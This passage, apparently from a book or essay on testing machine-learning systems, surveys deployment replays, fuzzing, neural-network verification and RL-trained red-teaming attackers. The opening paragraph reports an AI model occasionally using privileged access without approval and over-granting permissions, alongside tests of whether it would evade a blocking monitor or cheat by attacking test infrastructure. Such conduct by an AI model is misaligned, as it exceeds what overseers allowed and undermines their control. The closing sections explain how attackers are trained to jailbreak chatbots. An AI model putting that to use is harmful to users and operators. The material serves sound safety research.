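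OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lets us compare replayed coding tasks directly with constructed tests. In one constructed test, a second model blocked a command and the testers watched whether Astra would try to get round the block. In another, Astra could cheat on a very hard hacking task by attacking part of the test's own infrastructure. It never did either. But when OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra in rare cases used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated processes more permissions than they needed. A monitor raised about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than it did for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the two constructed tests alone would have given a misleading picture of how Astra behaves in ordinary work.

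### Where replays fall short

A replay gives an unbiased estimate only if it reproduces real use, and OpenAI's did so imperfectly. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were far larger. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would hack the calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live system. For GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall than assuming that each failure would stay as common as with the previous model, though it did better on most of the failures whose rates changed a lot.

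The sample can also be unrepresentative. Williams and colleagues' main study excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so it could not detect failures that only an attachment can trigger. WildChat is less representative of current use. About two thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents' work as for the rest.

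Even a perfect replay will usually miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Recognising a new kind of failure takes more than one sighting, which weakens the bound further. The audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. By the 3/N rule, that would rule out any new failure more common than about one in 230,000. Williams and colleagues claimed a weaker bound of one in 35,000, because the audit might miss a new kind of failure that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds at once.

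They suggest finding rarer failures by oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, much as Uesato and colleagues did with difficult poses. But if a new model comes with a new tool, the old conversations may contain nothing that would lead the model to misuse it, in which case reweighting them would not reveal the misuse.

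## What does fuzzing find and miss?

A fuzzer can try a thousand or more inputs a second, so it can reach failures that would rarely turn up in a sample of real use. But its inputs don't follow the operational profile, so a developer can't tell how often users would run into the failures it finds.

The most popular fuzzers use code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run, to decide which inputs to build on.

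### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Suppose the shop has a conventional program that reads the photos customers attach to complaints. The tester gives the fuzzer a few valid photos, called seeds. The fuzzer picks one and mutates it, for example by flipping a bit, deleting some bytes or copying a block to another place. It then runs the program on the mutated photo, while extra code in the program records which branches the run takes. A branch is one possible outcome of a decision in the code, such as whether the file is a GIF.

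If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for the developer. If the input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the pool of seeds and may mutate it again later. Otherwise it usually discards the input, picks another seed and starts again. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) studied two popular fuzzers of this kind, AFL and LibFuzzer, which also keep some inputs that run a branch they have already reached more often than before.

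Keeping partial successes can make a fuzzer much faster. Suppose a program reads the rest of a photo only if the first four bytes have particular values. A fuzzer that guesses all four at random succeeds about once in 256⁴ (4.3 billion) tries, which takes about 50 days at 1,000 tries a second. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps the input that reached it. Each byte then takes about 256 tries, assuming the fuzzer changes only that byte, so all four take about 1,024 tries, or one second.

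If the program compares all four bytes at once, a file with three correct bytes takes the same branch as a file with none, so the fuzzer again needs 4.3 billion tries. The tester can avoid the problem by supplying a valid photo as a seed.

### Which failures it favours

If a crash needs three unusual values in a file, and a mutation produces each of them once in 1,000 tries, the fuzzer needs about 3,000 tries when each value opens a new branch, because it can find them one at a time. When none of them does, it has to produce all three at once, which takes about a billion tries. Fuzzers therefore do well on failures that are close to a seed or can be reached through a series of new branches, but badly on those that need a rare combination of conditions with no new branches along the way.

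A fuzzer may also reach the faulty line without triggering the failure. A line that divides an order's total by its number of items runs for every order, but crashes only when the number is zero. The first ordinary order covers the line, and after that, coverage doesn't guide the fuzzer toward inputs that might bring the number to zero.

The judge also limits which failures a fuzzer can find. A basic fuzzer detects only crashes, so it misses a program that shows one customer another's order. Developers can make the judge stricter with sanitizers, which insert extra checks into the program (Böhme and Cadar, 2020, *Fuzzing*). These checks can catch a write to the wrong part of memory even if the program would have kept running. To catch a reply that is merely wrong, the tester needs some other source of right answers, such as a second program that does the same job. Testers have found errors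 even in partly verified compilers this way.

### The price of the next bug

Google had been fuzzing its own software and open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016. Böhme and Falk report that by 2020 this had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

One study examined how adding machines affects fuzzing, using over four years of processor time on almost 300 programs. Doubling the machines finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in a fixed time takes far more machines, because each additional bug multiplies the number needed. For example, each new bug found within 24 hours might require doubling the machines again.

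Böhme and Falk simulated the larger fleets from the records of ordinary campaigns, counting eight minutes on one machine as one minute on eight. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, so real fleets would do somewhat worse.

A simple arrangement of failure regions produces the same pattern. Suppose the fuzzer's detection rate per test is 1/2 for one region, 1/4 for another, 1/8 for a third, and so on. After T tests, it has probably found the regions with detection rates above 1/T. A thousand tests find about ten regions, two thousand find about eleven, and a million find about twenty.

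The failures that remain after fuzzing come from inputs the fuzzer rarely generates, but customers might run into one of them every day.

### Coverage as a measure of testing

Developers also use coverage as a score, expecting tests that run more of the code to find more bugs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites work by Böhme and colleagues in which the number of bugs found rose with coverage.

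In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found a moderate to high correlation between a test suite's coverage and its ability to detect faults. The correlation typically fell to low or moderate when they controlled for the number of tests, which they noted some earlier studies had not done. It Will Never Work in Theory, a site that reviews software research, concluded in 2021 that the number of tests has most of the predictive value.

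These results are compatible, because a fuzzer left running for longer both tries more inputs and covers more code. The number of bugs found would then rise with coverage even if coverage itself contributed little. High coverage is weak evidence that the bugs are gone, though low coverage is still a useful warning, because no test can trigger a bug in code that never runs.

### Bugs that survived years of fuzzing

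Since 2024, AI systems that read code have found bugs in programs that fuzzers had tested heavily. The best-documented case is a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) and Google DeepMind built an agent called Big Sleep, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related flaws. It found a function that expected a column number and mishandled −1, a value with a special meaning. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the same day, before it reached an official release.

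The team then investigated why fuzzing had missed the bug. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, was testing a build of SQLite without the extension that contained the function. Another fuzzing set-up used a version of the function from before the bug was introduced. Neither could have found the bug, even with more machines.

The team also ran AFL on the right program, with seeds that contained the two necessary keywords, but it found nothing in 150 hours of processor time. They tried to make the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to the list AFL uses for mutations, but concluded that it would find the bug quickly only from a seed very close to the crashing input. Coverage was not a reliable guide to this bug. They conceded that AFL is a poor tool for database queries because most mutated queries are invalid. They thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would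 probably be at least as effective as their agent.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 that show other ways fuzzing can miss failures. In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, existing fuzzers had rarely reached the faulty line because so many conditions had to hold first. According to SC Media, Claude found it by searching for function calls that are often vulnerable. Claude also fuzzed Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, but found nothing. It then read old security fixes and found similar code that still had the flaw.

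The bug in CGIF, a library for GIF images, came from the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. This is nearly always true, so ordinary images can pass through the code without triggering the bug. Anthropic noted that even tests covering every line and branch might miss a flaw like this, according to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*.

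Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a 16-year-old bug in the video library FFmpeg, in code that automated testing tools had "hit five million times" without catching the problem, according to Anthropic as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Those runs had not produced the conditions that make the code fail. Anthropic also reported a 27-year-old vulnerability in the operating system OpenBSD, though a bug's age alone doesn't show that anyone had fuzzed the relevant code thoroughly.

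These cases don't show that reading code is better than fuzzing overall. Developers had already fixed the bugs that fuzzers were good at finding, so almost any sufficiently different method would have had an advantage on the bugs that remained. Google Project Zero noted that AFL had been very productive on SQLite in 2015 but seemed to have reached saturation since then. A fair comparison would require running both methods on code that neither had searched before.

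Finding bugs faster also does little for users if nobody fixes them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects but knew of patches for only 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026).

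### Neuron coverage

A neural network performs much the same calculations on every input, so a handful of tests will run nearly all its code. Researchers therefore needed another measure to guide a fuzzer. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). A network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which produces a number, and a test covers a neuron if it pushes that number above a chosen threshold:

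neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test pushes above the threshold ÷ all neurons

All 10,000 test images in a standard set of handwritten digits together covered only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three networks, so there seemed to be plenty left for a guided search to explore. *TensorFuzz* (2018) then applied coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks, using its own measure of coverage.

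But the analogy with code is doubtful. In a program, covering a new line usually tests behaviour that earlier tests missed, but a newly active neuron may mean very little because the network's behaviour depends on the pattern across all its neurons. The coverage score also depends on the activation threshold. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

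Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage directly by changing two standard methods for fooling neural networks so that these also tried to raise coverage. They generated 2,095 test suites, with over 200,000 images, for eight networks that classified images or steered a car. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, and 33 showed a negative one. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher, with a negative correlation in 44 of 64 results. The researchers warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a search, though they don't call it useless.

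Earlier successes may have had a cause other than coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that inputs that fool a network exist almost everywhere in the space these measures divide up. A search for such inputs will therefore find some whether or not it increases coverage.

### Failures that aren't failures

A fuzzer that mutates photos may produce one that no customer would send or that nobody could recognise. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) used two automated checks and 220 human assessors to judge the validity of inputs from five generators on three classification tasks. The automated checks accepted 84% of the inputs as valid, but valid inputs did not always keep their expected labels.

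When developers fix failures by training, a mutation that changes an image's correct label is more dangerous than one that makes the image unrecognisable. Suppose a mutation turns a handwritten 3 into something people would read as an 8. The network outputs "8", but the judge still compares this with the original label, "3", and records a failure. The developer then trains the network to give the wrong answer. An unrecognisable image causes almost no failures in real use, so training on it mainly wastes effort.

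### Fuzzing agents

MDPFuzz (Pang et al., 2022) applies fuzzing to agents that make a series of decisions, often ones trained with RL. Each input is a starting situation, such as the positions of the cars on a road. The fuzzer begins with random situations and measures how much the agent's total reward changes when each one is altered slightly. It then mutates these situations, choosing the most sensitive ones most often, and runs the agent on the results. If the agent fails, the fuzzer records the failure. If not, it keeps the new situation if the agent earned less reward than before or passed through states unlike those in earlier runs. It measures this novelty with a statistical model of past runs instead of code coverage.

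Pang and colleagues reported that the novelty measure helped find more failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, the fuzzer stored a run's final situation instead of its initial one. With the bugs fixed, a fuzzer without the novelty measure found more failures than one with it in three of the four original tasks.

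Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both fuzzers, added three tasks and compared them with random testing, which the original study had not done. Each method got 5,000 tests per task. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks, so mutation helped. But the plain fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in every task, including 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task and 33% more in a driving simulator. In most tasks, MDPFuzz spent more time computing novelty than running the agent.

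The exception was a simulated moon landing, where all three methods did equally well. The agent there failed from only about 0.5% of starting situations, the lowest rate of the seven. Mazouni and Gotlieb first guessed that the failures were spread evenly, which would give a fuzzer no region to concentrate on. But when they mapped the agent's behaviour from four million starting situations, they found that the failures were clustered, and they could not explain why the fuzzers had not exploited this.

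The number of failures found also doesn't show how varied they are. In the driving simulator and a task where several agents navigate together, random testing found widely scattered failures, while the fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters. In the collision-avoidance task, each method seemed to find some failures that the others missed. This evidence is rough because it comes from projecting up to 406 dimensions onto two. Still, a hundred failures from one cluster may all belong to a single failure region, and training on them could help less than training on ten scattered ones.

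The shop could fuzz its language model similarly, by swapping words in old messages or splicing two conversations together. But this would take much more work than fuzzing a photo reader. A leak doesn't crash the model or run new code, so a judge has to read every reply, and each reply takes far longer than a run of a photo reader. The shop could keep the messages that the judge scores as closest to a leak, but its search would then tend to miss the same kinds of leaks that the judge misses.

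### Retraining on what a fuzzer found

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained image classifiers on the failures found by one search method and tested them with another. One method was DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer that transforms images, for example by blurring or rotating them. The other was a gradient attack, which repeatedly calculates how to change each pixel to increase the network's error and makes a small change in that direction.

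These were the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for three networks that read house numbers from photographs:

| Training images came from | Ordinary images | Fuzzer's images | Images from the gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fuzzer | +1.7 to +4.3 | +5.1 to +6.9 | 0 to +1.1 |
| The gradient attack | −3.9 to −6.1 | −4.8 to −5.2 | +44.6 to +50.6 |

Neither kind of training helped the networks with the other method's images. After training on the fuzzer's images, the networks still misclassified almost every image under the gradient attack. Training against the gradient attack made them slightly worse on the fuzzer's images.

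The gradient attack is a very harsh test because it searches for a damaging change to each image separately. A network could fail much less often in ordinary use and still score close to zero on it. Training on the failures the fuzzer found made these three networks better on ordinary images, so some of the benefit spread beyond the fuzzer's own tests. But networks that read handwritten digits hardly changed on ordinary images, and one that classified small colour photographs lost 16 points.

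According to Yan and colleagues, the benefits of training did not carry over between the two methods because the methods alter images in different ways. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated their study and tested this explanation by restricting the coverage-guided search to the kinds of change that a gradient attack can make. Training against the gradient attack still did not repair the failures that the search found.

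## What do formal verifiers find and miss?

A formal verifier can rule failures out, whereas a fuzzer that finds none in a million tries may still find one on the next. Given a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have, the verifier proves that the property holds for the whole set, returns a counterexample, or stops without an answer, usually because it has run out of time.

A failure region inside a proved set adds nothing to the remaining failure probability. The verifier never detects a region outside the set, so that region keeps its full failure rate q no matter how long the verifier runs.

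For image classifiers, the set usually consists of one photograph and every version of it in which each pixel changes by at most a small amount. The property is that the classifier gives them all the same label.

### Bounds on a tiny network

A simple network might have one input, x, which ranges from −1 to 1, and two units. Unit A outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Unit B outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network's output, y = A + B, is the absolute value of x, so its largest possible value is 1.

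Interval bounds take the least computation of any way to prove something about y. The verifier computes the lowest and highest value each unit can take, then combines them. A and B each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, which proves that y is always below 3.

It doesn't prove that y is always below 1.5, although that is true. The bound of 2 assumes that A and B can both be 1 at the same time, but A reaches 1 only at x = 1 and B only at x = −1. Interval bounds don't account for the two units sharing an input, and the resulting error grows from layer to layer in a deep network.

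A verifier can recover by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then B is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then A is 0 and y is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the property. However, each further unit may need another split, so 300 such units could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. When x is between −1 and 1, A is at most (1 + x)/2 and B is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and it gets a bound of 1 without splitting.

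If the property were instead that y stays below 0.9, no bound could prove it, and the verifier should return a counterexample such as x = 1.

### What current verifiers can settle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds like those above with splitting. It settled 94% of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came a close second. Its makers had the coding agent Claude Code write it over two months.

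One entrant, SuperSimple, was deliberately basic. It tries a gradient attack and then computes bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. On these problems, the more complex methods therefore mostly add proofs. A developer who only wants failures to train on can often find them with less computation.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. The winner had one such answer, the fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94, and an unfinished tool called Agate had 955. To catch false proofs, one set of problems contains planted counterexamples that gradient attacks rarely find.

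How much a proof covers depends heavily on the number of inputs. Some of the competition's networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have only 300 units and five inputs, so a property can cover a whole range of flight situations. The largest network, which classifies photographs, has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change.

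### Retraining on counterexamples

Counterexamples can be added directly to the training data. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) did this for a network that detects cars. Their program pasted one to three cars onto pictures of roads and varied the cars' positions and the brightness, contrast and colour of the scene. Because the program had placed the cars, it could label every picture correctly. It added the pictures the network got wrong to the training set, and the researchers then retrained the network. They report that this worked better than the usual practice of adding rotated or cropped copies of existing pictures.

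The program also kept a table of what the failures had in common, such as the car model or the background, and could use it to generate more pictures likely to cause failures. Pictures generated this way are less varied. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes a later toolkit with the same kind of loop. According to the paper, samplers that learn from earlier results efficiently produce similar counterexamples, while samplers that ignore earlier results suit a developer who wants diverse ones.

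Dreossi and colleagues searched by sampling, so they could not prove that no failures were left. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) closes the loop with a verifier. Suppose a motor has to keep a pole upright. A Lyapunov function gives each state of the pole a number, rather like its energy, which is zero when the pole is upright and still and positive otherwise. If the number falls along every path the pole can take, the pole must settle upright. The method trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together, in three steps:

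1. The learner adjusts both until they satisfy these conditions on the states in the training set.
2. A solver searches the whole permitted range of states for one that breaks the conditions.
3. Any such state joins the training set, and the learner starts again.

The loop ends when the solver proves that no violating state exists. The solver tolerates a small numerical error, so it sometimes returns a state that comes close to breaking the conditions but doesn't. These false alarms waste some training but don't weaken the final proof.

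In this loop, the developer doesn't have to guess how widely a repair works, because the next round checks the whole range again. But the rounds may never end, because each repair can cause a new failure.

Each round also takes a lot of computation. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses a different exact solver and can either add the counterexamples it finds to the training set or directly reduce the worst violation. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) replaces the exact solver at this stage of training with a gradient search for bad states. Each round then takes less computation, but a search that finds no bad states doesn't prove that there are none, so a developer who wants a guarantee still has to run a verifier at the end.

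### Training on the bound

In certified training, the developer computes a bound on the worst loss that any permitted change to an input could cause and trains the network to lower that bound, without using counterexamples.

In the tiny network, the interval bound of 2 was too high to prove that y stays below 1.5. Suppose training multiplies both units' outputs by 0.7. The interval bound falls to 1.4, and the proof succeeds, but the network now outputs 0.7 for an input of 1, where the right answer is 1. The original network already kept y below 1.5, so training made it less accurate only to let a crude method prove this.

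Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that this trade can be worthwhile. Interval bounds are often very loose on an ordinary network, but training the network on them makes them tight. With a carefully chosen training schedule, this simple method beat more sophisticated ones on three standard image datasets.

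The drawback is still large. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers that a competition organiser trained with a method derived from this one. The "proved" column shows the share of test images that the network classified correctly and for which a verifier, given up to 1,000 seconds per image, proved that no permitted change would alter the answer.

| Test images and network | Permitted change per colour value | Accuracy | Proved | Verifier ran out of time |
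|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A change of 8/255 is hard for a person to see, yet guarding against it lowers the standard network's ordinary accuracy by 26 points compared with guarding against 2/255. The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is better. The verifier completed fewer proofs for the wide network in the second row than for the standard one, but if it had finished every proof it abandoned, the wide network would have led by 74.6% to 72.6%.

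Each of these proofs covers one test photograph and its near-copies. A new photograph almost certainly falls outside all of them and would need its own proof. The 66% is therefore only a sample estimate of how often such a proof would succeed on new photographs, much like a failure rate from random testing.

### Failures next to the proof

Ordinary software offers better evidence of what happens after a proof, because people have tested verified programs for years. One such program is CompCert, a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. Its developers proved that most of the translation preserves the code's meaning.

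In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, which writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and suspected any compiler whose compiled program gave a different answer from the others. They reported more than 325 bugs over three years. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

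Six of the wrong-code bugs in CompCert were in its unverified front end, which reads the source code. One made a compiled program treat −1 as larger than 1. Two more bugs came from a gap in the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert could generate an instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit into the 16 bits available for it. The description put no limit on the number because its developers assumed that the next tool would reject anything too large, which it did.

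Yang and colleagues found no such bugs in CompCert's verified middle part, where compilers rearrange code to make it faster. They had designed Csmith to stress this part and had found bugs there in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, Csmith had tested CompCert's latest development version for about six years of processor time without finding a wrong-code error. CompCert's main developer had by then extended the proofs to some of the front-end code that had failed.

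Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in three verified research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Four comparable unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year. The researchers caution against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users.

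Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One system, Chapar, had a valid proof that relied on the assumption that the network delivers every message exactly once, but its developers used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could make the server overwrite new data with old data.

Two bugs were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the IronFleet system to turn off its protection against carrying out the same request twice. The program still passed verification because the specification did not require that protection. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

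The other three were in the verification tools. The worst made IronFleet's build tool accept any program, including one that asserted a falsehood, whenever the prover crashed. The prover did crash, because its package contained incompatible files. A developer can easily catch this kind of error by giving the verifier a program that should fail.

### Rounding errors

Proofs about neural networks often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every calculation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images where this difference leads to a wrong answer. They started with images for which a verifier had proved that no small change would alter the classification, and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering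 the classification, and made tiny random adjustments until rounding caused the network to misclassify the image.

Attempts to contradict the proof succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 64 images on each of five standard implementations of the same network. The number of successes ranged from 8 of 64 images with one implementation to 32 with another. A proof may therefore hold for a network on one chip and fail on another.

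Rounding errors can lead a verifier to certify a network as robust on an input where it can still fail. Jia and Rinard had to adjust the brightness of their images to find such failures, while *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports them for unaltered test images. Few customers would run into one by accident, but an attacker could look for them. A verifier can prevent the problem by allowing for the worst possible rounding at every step, but it then needs an exact description of how the deployed software does its arithmetic.

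The problem also affects competitions. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recomputed every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that fell short of violating the property by at most 0.0001 still earned full points but could not invalidate another tool's proof. Two tools could therefore both score points for opposite answers to the same problem.

### Tools that look for known patterns

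Many developers use static bug detectors, which are much lighter than verifiers. A static bug detector analyzes code without running it and warns about patterns that often indicate a mistake, such as a function that ignores one of its arguments. It scales to very large programs, but the absence of a warning doesn't prove that the code is free of bugs.

In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three popular bug detectors on 594 real bugs from 15 Java projects. Together, the detectors found 27 of the bugs, or less than 5%. Only four of those 27 were found by more than one detector, and none by all three.

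An earlier study had put the share of bugs found at 50% to 95%, because it counted a bug as found whenever a detector gave any warning about a faulty line. One detector flagged up to 57% of all lines, so many of these matches were coincidences. Habib and Pradel read each candidate warning to check whether it described the actual bug.

They also examined 20 of the missed bugs. Fourteen were specific to what the program was for, such as a special case the programmer had forgotten, and matched no general pattern. To find such a bug, a tool needs a description of what the program should do. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017) likewise reports that running a program reveals completely different defects from those the detectors find, so a team that replaced its tests with a detector would miss the defects that testing reveals.

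### What a verifier can do for a language model

None of the networks in the 2026 competition is a large language model. The closest in design are two image classifiers built as transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each has about 70,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. Their makers kept them shallow and replaced a standard component to make verification easier. The classifiers get only about 60% of ordinary test images right, and the problems involve changes of just 1/255 per colour value.

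Another set of problems concerns text. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. One version deals with people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other with medical questions. The makers reworded each sentence in many ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists of numbers, and used the verifier to try to prove that the small network puts every point in the box in the same class. A customer's rewording may still fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Such a network could screen messages before they reach a chatbot, but the proof wouldn't cover the chatbot's replies.

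Even with a much faster verifier, the shop would lack an exact definition of "private". The code around the model is easier to specify. The shop could prove that its order-lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's records. The model would then never receive a neighbour's order, so it could not mix up the orders of people who share an address, regardless of its training. As with Chapar, the proof would depend on an assumption about the code next to it, in this case that the login system has identified the right customer.

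## What do trained attackers find and miss?

A trained attacker needs only a judge that can score individual replies, not the exact definition of failure that a verifier needs. It uses the scores to get better at causing failures.

In games and control, researchers call such an attacker an adversarial policy. They freeze a trained agent, such as a program that plays Go, and use RL to train an opponent to beat it. Because the agent no longer changes, the opponent can try the same trick thousands of times and learn how the agent responds. The opponent doesn't have to play well in general, as long as it can steer the game into positions that this agent handles badly.

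When the victim is a language model, each of the attacker's moves is a prompt, and the judge's score replaces a win or a loss.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

Yun and colleagues give the usual objective. The attacker maximises

average judge score − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the attacker's probabilities for prompts differ from those of the language model it started as. Penalizing this distance keeps the prompts close to natural language, and β sets the penalty's weight.

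This objective doesn't reward finding a second kind of failure. Suppose the shop's model leaks in 90% of conversations when the attacker asks about parcels and in 60% when it asks about refunds. An attacker that splits its prompts evenly averages 0.75, while one that asks only about parcels averages 0.9, so without a penalty the best attacker never asks about refunds.

With the penalty, the best attacker produces each prompt with a probability proportional to

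(probability under the original model) × e^(score/β)

If the original model was equally likely to write either question and β is 0.1, the trained attacker asks about parcels roughly 20 times (e³) as often as about refunds. At β = 0.05, the ratio is about 400.

A large β causes a different problem because it keeps the attacker's outputs close to the original model's. If the original model writes garbled text once in a million prompts, the trained attacker will hardly ever write it either, even if garbled text would succeed as an attack every time.

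Training details can add to the narrowing. Many recent attackers are trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of RL that compares several prompts written for the same goal. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used groups of 16 and scored each prompt 1 for success or 0 for failure. If only one of the 16 succeeds, its score is almost four standard deviations above the group's average, so training pushes the attacker strongly toward whatever that prompt did. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the attacker learns nothing about that goal.

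Perez and colleagues found this trade-off in the experiments that started the field. They first had a language model write 500,000 questions without RL and sent them to a chatbot, which gave an offensive reply to 3.7%. They then trained the attacker with RL at three penalty weights. At the lowest weight, more than 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% contained the word "invisible". At the highest, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human adversaries. The attacker with the lowest penalty did best by failure count, but training the chatbot on its questions would mostly repair one failure region.

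### Rewarding variety

An obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for variety. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper et al., 2023) rewarded prompts that differed from others in the same batch. Without this reward, the attacker produced a very narrow set of prompts, some of which just repeated the words "would you". *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld et al., 2024) rewarded prompts that differed from earlier ones. *DiveR-CT* (2024) criticises such rewards because they shrink as training goes on, presumably because almost any new prompt resembles something in a long enough history.

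*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a two-step method. First, a language model generates thousands of specific goals, each with a yes-or-no question that the judge uses to check whether the target did what the goal describes. The attacker then works on one goal at a time, starting from an example attack and earning less reward if its own attack strays far from the example. It makes several attempts at each goal, and later attempts earn more reward if they differ from all the earlier ones.

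The researchers measured the difference between texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the texts become less alike. An attacker could increase this distance just by changing the subject, so in one version the researchers first removed the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, leaving a part that should mostly reflect style.

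They tested their attackers on GPT-4 Turbo and compared them with earlier methods:

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of prompts | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no RL | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| RL on the judge's score only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| RL with novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| RL with generated goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
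| Generated goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

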